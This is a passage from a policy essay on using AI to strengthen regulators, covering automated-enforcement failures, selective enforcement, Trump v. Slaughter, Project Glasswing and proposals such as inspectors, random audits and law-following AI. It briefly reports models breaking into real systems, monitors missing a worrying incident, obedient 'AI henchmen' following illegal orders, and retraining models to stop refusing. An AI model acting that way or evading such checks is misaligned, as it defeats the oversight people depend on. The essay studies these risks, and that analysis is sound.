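Defenders of automated enforcement can reply that these were faults of design and law. Robodebt would have been unlawful even if clerks had done the averaging by hand. Dutch officials ruined families with an all-or-nothing rule that needed no computer, and the IRS chose to look for overclaimed credits. The two systems that mainly followed fixed rules, Robodebt and MiDAS, were far less sophisticated than a modern AI, which could have detected that a student with no wages in June was not working that month. People also make biased decisions, and automated decisions can be easier to test. Elzayn and colleagues could measure the effect of a different instruction, which is much harder with thousands of human inspectors.

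Much of this is persuasive, so none of the four cases proves that automated enforcement must fall on the weak. But automation made the faults worse. Before Robodebt, Australian officials examined about 20,000 income discrepancies a year and often contacted employers to check them. The automated scheme raised this to about 20,000 a week and left the checking to the person accused. A bad rule that might have harmed a few thousand people a year could now harm hundreds of thousands.

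The design faults also came from efforts to save money or time. Robodebt saved money by making the accused do the investigating, and MiDAS did so by removing the people who might have noticed an error. In 2025 Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. Many had been on holiday, and the records had missed their return. To speed up the process, the authority had dropped a check against payroll data that would have shown that many parents still worked in Britain. It apologised after journalists reported the errors.

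Better law does not always fix an automated system. In 2022 Australia changed its rules so that officials had to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling their payments. But the computer system kept cancelling payments under the old rules for more than two years. In 2025 the national ombudsman found that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully.

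## Who controls a regulator armed with powerful AI

Even if the first five premises held and a state with powerful AI could detect and punish almost any violation, effective oversight would still depend on whom the state chose to punish. An agency's obedient AI would serve whoever directs the agency, so it would help an official ruin a critic or spare a friend as diligently as it would help one catch tax cheats.

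The automated schemes that harmed benefit claimants went wrong mostly because of cost-cutting, harsh rules and careless design. Better AI might prevent some of those mistakes, but it would make deliberate misuse easier. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider AI that can match skilled people at any decision-making task. They argue that even if such AI is under human control and broadly serves human interests, the people in charge of it can use it to destroy freedom. They expect a few people to make the decisions unless there are deliberate arrangements to share control.

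### When nearly everyone has broken a rule

Selective enforcement means pursuing some violators and sparing others for reasons unrelated to what they did. Officials can pursue only the violations they know about, so weak detection limits whom they can target. Suppose businesses commit an average of three minor violations a year, spread at random, so that about 95 percent commit at least one. If the regulator detects 2 percent of violations, it has evidence against only about 6 percent of businesses, and an official who wants to punish a particular critic will usually have no violation to pursue. If AI detects every violation, the official can bring a genuine case against about 95 percent of critics.

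The agency may still have enough lawyers for only 1,000 cases a year. In that case, better detection hardly changes how many businesses it punishes, but it gives officials far more freedom to choose which ones. The chosen businesses cannot plead innocence, and US courts rarely review an agency's choice of targets.

In a concurring opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on the president's control over regulators, Justice Neil Gorsuch cites a 1990s estimate that prosecutors could enforce more than 300,000 federal regulations with criminal charges. He adds that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a series of actions by several.

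An agency can sometimes influence a company without bringing a case. Gorsuch mentions that in September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission objected to a late-night host's remarks and warned broadcasters of "additional work" for the agency if they did not act. ABC suspended the show the same day but brought it back within a week.

Enforcing every rule against everyone would cause different problems. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police usually ignore rolling stops, but the US road safety regulator had the software recalled in 2022. If every human driver received a fine for every rolling stop, voters would probably demand a new law within weeks. Under selective enforcement, most drivers never pay, so the old law survives and officials can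 still use it against the few they choose.

Bullock and colleagues fear that perfect enforcement could freeze existing laws, but they also think it could expose outdated ones and prompt reform. *The Right to Break the Law?* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* is a thought experiment set a few years after the invention of a machine that reports nearly every crime. In it, prosecutors lose discretion while legislatures and juries gain power. This shift seems plausible if the public can see the reports, because prosecutors would have to explain the cases they ignored, but if only the agency can see them, its discretion grows.

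### Staff who can refuse

Until now, governments have needed many people to carry out a campaign against their opponents, and some of those people have refused. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of Democrats to investigate. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked it in a safe. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a more recent example from South Korea, where several military commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024.

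Staff cannot be relied on to refuse improper orders. From 1969 to 1973, a special IRS unit kept files on more than 11,000 people and organisations, many of them chosen for their politics. Staff can also obstruct lawful policies they dislike, and an elected government can fairly object to that.

Still, an improper order is easier to hide when fewer people are involved, just as a firm's violation is. If AI does most of the work on the order, far fewer officials know about it and could leak it. An obedient AI will not refuse the order or report it unless somebody has designed it to do so.

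Some existing safeguards rely on people doing the work. A 1998 law makes it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and requires IRS employees to report any such request to the agency's watchdog. If a political appointee at the IRS could type the same request into an AI system, perhaps no other employee would see it.

Even without misconduct, a large bureaucracy limits what a leader can do. DiNapoli (2026) quotes law professor Alan Rozenshtein as saying that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". A president cannot personally supervise thousands of investigators, who each interpret instructions a little differently. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Functions), Rozenshtein discusses how automated systems might act as a presidential "oracle" that applies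 one person's preferences throughout the government.

### Trump v. Slaughter

US law used to limit the president's control over certain regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five seats. No more than three commissioners can belong to one party, and they serve staggered seven-year terms. The president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after President Roosevelt fired a conservative commissioner, and Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar structures.

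These agencies were never fully independent. The president nominated the commissioners and usually chose the chair, and the FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next. But a commissioner who refused to pursue the president's enemies could keep the job, and members of the other party could see what the agency was doing and object.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them. He reasoned that because the Constitution gives that power to the president,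 the president must be able to dismiss at will those who use it.

The Court left open whether the same is true of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and of specialist judges such as those of the Tax Court. In a separate decision that day, the Court held that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case against dismissal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The *Slaughter* ruling changed little at the IRS, because the president could already dismiss its head.

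Roberts's main practical argument is that voters cannot hold anyone responsible when power is spread among officials they did not elect. If the president controls the regulators, voters know whom to blame and remove for bad regulation. He also doubts that independence keeps politics out, since officials free of the president may become more obedient to Congress. Gorsuch points out that even the commissioner in the 1935 case seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty.

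Justice Sonia Sotomayor replies in dissent that protection from dismissal stopped presidents from using agencies against their enemies or to reward allies. Without it, she argues, the other safeguards are much weaker. A president can get around the limit on how many seats one party may hold by firing the other party's commissioners, and the FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled.

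Roberts's argument is stronger for general policy than for individual cases. If the FTC stopped challenging mergers, voters could notice and blame the president. They would have much more trouble noticing that the agency had investigated one company and ignored another with the same record. A president might also gain votes by punishing an unpopular company.

Gorsuch joined the majority but shares some of the dissent's concern. Congress gave these agencies power to make rules and decide disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls that power too. Gorsuch would have the courts return much of that power to Congress and to judges. The ruling removes a legal obstacle to directing enforcement centrally, and AI may also be making such direction more practical.

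### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe freedom as a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for society to restrain. On a graph of the state's power against society's, countries in the corridor stay close to the diagonal. A stronger state is therefore compatible with freedom if society also becomes better able to organise, protest and remove its rulers.

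*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI to place countries on this graph, with Britain in the 1830s as one example. Acemoglu and Robinson see balanced growth in that period, when contested reforms changed the state while new industrial towns, newspapers and political unions strengthened society.

Bullock and colleagues argue that advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. AI could give the state unprecedented powers of surveillance and control, or spread faster among private groups than in government and leave the state unable to govern. They expect an arms race over legibility, or how much of society the state can see. Governments would use AI to analyse people's activities, while people and firms would use it to create financial structures and identities that officials cannot understand.

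Strengthening the regulator is therefore only half the task in the proposal to answer AI with AI. The theory gives little guidance on how much strengthening would be too much. It also groups under "society" both a company with its own frontier model and a family that receives benefits. The same enforcement AI might be too weak to control the company and strong enough to frighten the family, so a country could have both problems at once.

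### Checks on the state's own AI

Forethought considers existing checks weak where governments have exclusive powers, including punitive law enforcement. Contracts often prevent AI companies from keeding data about how governments use their models, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to find out. Forethought therefore wants governments to log their use of AI comprehensively and to treat the logs as federal records, which officials cannot lawfully destroy at will. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a body like the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance.

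Such logs could be very useful for detecting selective enforcement. Suppose an agency's AI finds that 10,000 firms have committed the same violation, and 500 of them have publicly criticised the government. If the agency brings 200 cases without regard to politics, about ten should be against critics. Sixty would be very strong evidence of bias. But an auditor could not tell from a log of cases alone that officials had deliberately added two critics, because twelve is well within the range of chance. The auditor would also need the instructions given to the AI. Even these might not be enough, because officials could agree on targets in conversation and then give the AI an innocent-looking criterion that selected them.

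Overseers would need their own AI to read so many records. Forethought suggests training lawmakers and judges to use AI, building tools for them, and expanding the Government Accountability Office's capacity to audit AI in national security. It argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than people, because it reasons in writing and creates records automatically. This advantage has limits. Anthropic found that monitors reading its models' reasoning would have missed its most worrying incident.

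A legislature with access to the logs may still not use them well. A majority from the president's party may not want to look, and members could use what they learn to protect donors. In the IRS's dispute with Microsoft, congressional oversight aligned closely with the firm's interests. A court or an independent auditor would be less exposed to these pressures, and could examine tax records and ongoing investigations in confidence.

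Law-following AI, which Forethought also proposes for government, could partly replace the check that staff now provide by refusing illegal orders. It would help less with selective enforcement, in which every target may really have broken a rule. The AI could refuse only if the law forbade choosing targets for political reasons and the AI could recognise the motive behind an instruction.

Limits on punishment could reduce the danger more directly. *AI and Microdirectives*, an essay on Schneier on Security, suggests extending proposed bans on surveillance technology to automated enforcement. But a general ban would also protect large firms that hide serious violations. A narrower limit could let agencies use AI freely to investigate large companies but restrict how they use it to penalise individuals for minor violations. Agencies could also choose which minor violators to penalise by public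 lottery, so officials would have no discretion to abuse.

Legislatures could also repeal rules that nearly everyone breaks. In the earlier example, if repeal cut the average business from three violations a year to one every ten years, the share of businesses that regulators could bring a case against would fall from 95 percent to about 10 percent, even with perfect detection.

Such limits would be easier to adopt before a president has the tools. Gorsuch notes that a president can veto a law that takes power back, so Congress may need two thirds of both houses to recover a power it gave away by a simple majority.

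### Whether a weak regulator is the nearer danger

Forethought acknowledges that some of its rules may slow the government's adoption of AI, and prefers safeguards that do little to reduce capability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* treats slow adoption as the greater risk, arguing that, by default, AI will cause slow governments to fragment or retreat to a few core functions. Bullock's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* warns that moving too slowly lets bad actors "run circles" around the government, and that moving too fast risks AI surveillance.

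There is plenty of evidence for the first danger. The IRS audits fewer than one in a thousand large partnerships, and the EU's AI Office began enforcement with 36 people. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a government's fraud model flagged fake firms and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently on the findings. Governments with these limits seem a long way from punishing every violation.

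This is a good reason not to delay useful tools until every safeguard is ready, but a weak regulator can still be dangerous to the people it chooses to pursue. A regulator that can't bring the thousands of cases needed to deter a whole industry may still manage the handful needed to intimidate a few critics. Even the few partnership audits the IRS still carries out could be enough to harass the partnerships that had given most to the president's opponents.

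## Ways to give the regulator an advantage rather than equality

A regulator can still lose to a large firm that has the same AI, because the firm knows where the evidence is and can often spend more on the dispute. Several proposals would give the regulator something the firm lacks, or shift work from the regulator to the firm. These proposals would also strengthen whoever controls the regulator, which is a reason to prefer the ones that give officials little choice over whom to target.

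### Getting the best model first

Suppose a developer gave a tax authority each new model six months before selling it to companies. At the pace METR found, the authority's AI could handle tasks about three times as long as the companies' AI could. The first two premises, that the regulator obtains equal AI and uses it in time, would then hold, but only if the agency could install a model quickly. A six-month security assessment would use up the whole head start.

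Anthropic has tried early access in cybersecurity. In April 2026 it announced that it would not make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available, because it was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Instead, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days. In June it added about 150 organisations. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would be short.

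Some public bodies had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. CISA, which leads the defence of US civilian networks, had no access two weeks after the launch, although the National Security Agency did (Axios, *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). By July CISA was scanning federal software with the model in a pilot (Lagonsin, *CISA uses Anthropic AI to scan federal code for flaws*, 2026). An official at Germany's central bank urged European governments to request access too (The Star, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026). In October it was still unclear whether the unpublished US testing framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

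A few members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

The model made finding flaws much easier. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners, and they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

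Fixing the flaws was harder, at least in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) described a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had reported fewer than 5,000 of 37,966 open-source findings through its public ledger, which listed 217 as fixed.

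The ledger probably misses some fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, pointed out that it listed 202 in September, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a group of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos was better at this work than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust figures they cannot check. That criticism is fair, but Mythos probably did have a lead, since Britain's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot tell how large the lead was.

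A regulator with a head start would be more like the volunteers than like Mozilla. Mozilla could fix its own code and wanted to, whereas a tax authority has to persuade someone else to pay, and its officials could still be working through the findings when the firms got the same model. The head start also depends on the developer's willingness to grant it. A regulator of AI developers would get none, because the developer always has its own model first.

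### Inspectors inside the firm

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Its rules give them the same immediate access that regular plant employees have and forbid the plant from announcing their arrival. Inspectors like these help most with the third premise, finding violations, because the firm has much less control over what they see.

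A resident inspector at an AI developer could check which models were running, read transcripts the company had not selected, and run the regulator's own AI on the company's systems. This is one of the few ways to observe models that developers use internally and never sell. Ten inspectors at each of five developers would make a team of 50, small for a government but larger than the 36-person unit the EU's AI Office had when it began enforcement.

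Even so, resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's lid. The operator later agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the commission.

Dozens of examiners from two banking regulators were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost about $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data out of its reports, and that one of the regulators had failed to follow up when the bank repeatedly breached its own risk limits.

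Inspectors who spend years with a firm's staff may come to share their view of what is normal. The nuclear commission therefore moves resident inspectors after at most seven years, although this loses their knowledge of the plant. AI could send every breach of a risk limit to officials outside the firm as well as to the inspector, who would then have to explain letting one pass.

### Paying insiders to come forward

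Rewards could partly make up for having fewer insiders. In the earlier example of a firm where only three people know about a violation, if each person's chance of reporting it in a year rose from 1 to 10 percent, the regulator's chance of hearing about it would rise from 3 to 27 percent.

The US tax agency has long paid for such information. Between 2007 and 2025, its whistleblower office paid more than $1.3 billion in awards on $7.4 billion collected with whistleblowers' help. The government gave up about 18 cents of each dollar, though it might have collected some of the money without the whistleblowers. Whistleblowers in the larger cases have often waited a decade or more for payment, because the agency normally has to finish the audit, win any appeal and collect the tax first.

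The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. In the preceding 12 months it received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people. AI would make it easy to send thousands of plausible false tips, so an agency would need a way to filter them out without losing the real ones.

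Rewards based on penalties work badly where penalties are small. California's frontier AI law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never qualify for an award under the SEC's threshold, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million. An AI researcher with shares worth several million dollars would need a much larger reward to risk losing them. California's law protects some employees who report risks, while New York's has no such protection, according to Kwon and Casper. Rewards also don't help if the firm used only obedient AI to carry out the violation and nobody else knows about it.

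### Making the firm do the searching

Normally the regulator has to prove that a firm broke a rule. If the law instead makes the firm prove that it complied, the firm loses when the evidence is unclear, so it has a reason to keep good records. This helps with the third premise and with the fifth, which is about prevailing against the firm.

Suppose a regulator accuses 100 firms, half of them guilty. The evidence proves that 20 are guilty and 30 are innocent. The other 50 cases are unclear, and involve 30 guilty firms and 20 innocent ones. If the regulator has to prove guilt, it punishes 20 guilty firms and no innocent ones. If the firms have to prove their innocence, it punishes all 50 guilty firms and 20 innocent ones.

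Whether that is acceptable depends on who has to supply the proof. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare rules both made individuals prove their innocence, often with records they did not have, with disastrous results. A large company can reasonably keep a log of what its AI did. But even a company may be asked to prove something it cannot, as the research on rigged financial products showed for honest banks.

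A narrower rule would reverse the burden of proof only when a firm withholds evidence. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, take this approach for products sold after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. These rules apply to compensation claims by injured people, but a legislature could give regulators a similar presumption.

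Strict liability goes further by making a firm responsible for a violation even if it took reasonable care and intended no harm. Managers could no longer protect the firm from liability by giving an obedient AI a vague order and asking no questions. This would not help the regulator detect violations, but it could make them easier to prove. In the earlier example of a €3 billion maximum fine, raising the chance of proving the case and winning any appeal from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the expected fine from €375 million to €675 million.

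Strict corporate liability might make detection harder. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, argued in 1994 that it can discourage firms from looking for their own violations, because whatever they find can be used against them. A large reduction in penalties for firms that report themselves would lessen this problem. It would not help when a firm can cause more harm than it can pay for, because a company worth €10 billion has no more to lose from causing €100 billion of damage than from causing €10 billion.

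A legislature can also ban arrangements that nobody can audit. It could limit partnerships to three tiers or prohibit ownership loops. For AI, it could forbid developers from running agents on important systems without keeping transcripts. The regulator would then need to show only that a fourth tier existed or that a transcript was missing, and would not have to work out what either one concealed.

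Such bans can prohibit useful arrangements, and firms may find new arrangements that are just as hard to follow. *Technical Perspective*, the commentary on the rigged products, asks whether there are any derivatives that sellers cannot manipulate. If there are, a regulator could approve those instead of trying to list all the dangerous ones. A firm could also seek approval for a new structure by showing that the regulator's AI can trace the money through it. Firms would then be allowed to do more as AI improved.

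### Choosing some audits at random

A model that chooses whom to audit learns only from those audits. If it sends inspectors only to restaurants, the agency will collect no evidence about builders, and next year's model will probably choose restaurants again. Auditing a random sample of firms gives the model unbiased data, and a firm with the same AI can't predict whether it will be audited.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Peter Henderson and colleagues used data from the IRS's random audits to test ways of choosing which taxpayers to audit. They found that an agency could add enough randomness to its targeting to estimate how much tax people underreported while giving up little revenue.

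In 2003, Brazil's federal government began fighting corruption by choosing municipalities by public lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money, and publishing the results. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent. The effect is modest, but the lottery also prevented officials from using the audits to target political opponents. Random selection therefore helps with the sixth premise, aiming at those who most need watching, as well as with finding violations.

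Random auditing is much less useful for rare violations. If one firm in 1,000 is breaking a rule, 200 random audits have only an 18 percent chance of including a violator. Choosing firms at random also makes little sense when there are only five, though a regulator could randomly choose the day of a visit or the records to read. But a random sample of records can still miss rare incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. If each occurred in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 percent chance of including any of them.

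### Licensed private verifiers

To get around governments' trouble with hiring and purchasing, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy services from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete on the quality and cost of their methods. The government would check the regulators' results and could withdraw their licences.

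A private verifier could pay market salaries and start using a new model within days, so the proposal helps with the first two premises. Its weakness is that the company chooses and pays its own verifier, so a verifier that reports more problems may lose customers to one that reports fewer.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem is, and that better rules can reduce it. Factories there chose and paid private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and their factories cut pollution. A market for AI verifiers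 would probably need similar rules, which would remove much of the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark want.

California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to write licensed verifiers into law. Under the original version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against some injury lawsuits. The defence would have given companies a reason to take part, but a weak certificate could have left injured people worse off than no certificate. The frontier AI laws that California and New York had adopted by the start of 2026 did not include such a scheme.

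### AI that refuses illegal orders

The measures so far don't stop the firm's AI from obeying illegal orders. Law-following AI would refuse them. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues set out this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025), where they call AIs that would obey such orders "AI henchmen". They mean it to apply to governments' own AI agents too.

Law-following AI reduces the number of violations a regulator has to find, and partly replaces the employees who might have refused to help commit them. It does not directly repair any of the six premises.

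Even if AI agents refused clearly illegal orders, many violations would remain. Kolt describes a founder who has AI agents research a market, build a prototype and prepare a pitch for investors. None of these instructions is illegal, but one agent might breach a website's terms while collecting data, and another might write forecasts so optimistic that they amount to fraud. Agents that only screened their instructions would miss both problems. If they judged their own conduct, they would have to apply the law to uncertain facts and would sometimes refuse lawful work.

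Adopting law-following AI means giving up pure obedience, which concedes part of the case against relying on enforcement alone. If equally capable AI let the state punish enough violations to deter the rest, the firm's AI would not need to refuse anything. Supporters of enforcement can reply that human societies have always relied on both enforcement and people's refusal to break the law. Police forces can be as small as they are partly because most employees would not commit a serious crime just because a manager asked.

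Someone also has to check that the AI refuses illegal requests. This should be easier than checking what every firm does with it, because a few developers supply models to millions of users, and a regulator could test each model before it went on sale. But users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, and developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which aren't trained to refuse, for their own work. The safeguard is therefore weakest at the companies with the most capable AI. It also depends on the quality of the law, since a law-following AI in a dictatorship would obey the dictator's laws.

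A related idea is to compel a firm's AI to give evidence. American companies have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, so a court can already order them to hand over their AI's records. Questioning the AI is less reliable, because an obedient AI would give whatever answers the firm wanted. Investigators could get around this by returning a saved copy to an earlier point in its work and changing what it sees, which they could not do with a human witness. Anthropic used this method after its models broke into real systems. But the firm would have to keep the copy and the transcripts, and it would have a strong incentive not to unless the law required it.

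### Before the harm or after it

Some of these measures can stop a violation before it does any harm, while others mostly make it more expensive afterwards.

| Measure | What it mainly improves | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Obtaining AI and using it in time | Before, if somebody can act on the findings |
| Resident inspectors | Finding violations | Before, if they can halt the activity |
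| Whistleblower rewards | Finding violations | Usually after |
| Reversed burdens and strict liability | Proving violations | After, except through deterrence |
| Bans on unauditable structures | Finding violations | Before |
| Random audits | Finding violations and choosing targets | Usually after |
| Licensed verifiers | Obtaining AI and using it in time | Before, if the firm needs a certificate to operate |
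| Law-following AI | Reducing the number of violations | Before |

Acting afterwards is often enough for tax fraud, because the state can recover the money with interest, but it is not enough for harm that no payment could repair.

Preventive measures impose costs on honest firms too. Suppose 1,000 new products are each worth €1 million a month to the public, and a regulator delays them all by three months to find one that is dangerous. The delay costs €3 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the dangerous product would have done more harm than that. Most products would not, so a legislature would do better to require advance approval only where the possible harm is very large or irreversible.

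AI developers' internal models are the hardest case for a regulator, because a developer could use one to do harm before seeking approval to sell it. A verifier whose job begins when the model goes on the market would not see this use, and the internal version might not refuse illegal orders. The remaining safeguards are resident inspectors with the power to halt a model's use, and employees willing to report a plan before the company carries it out.
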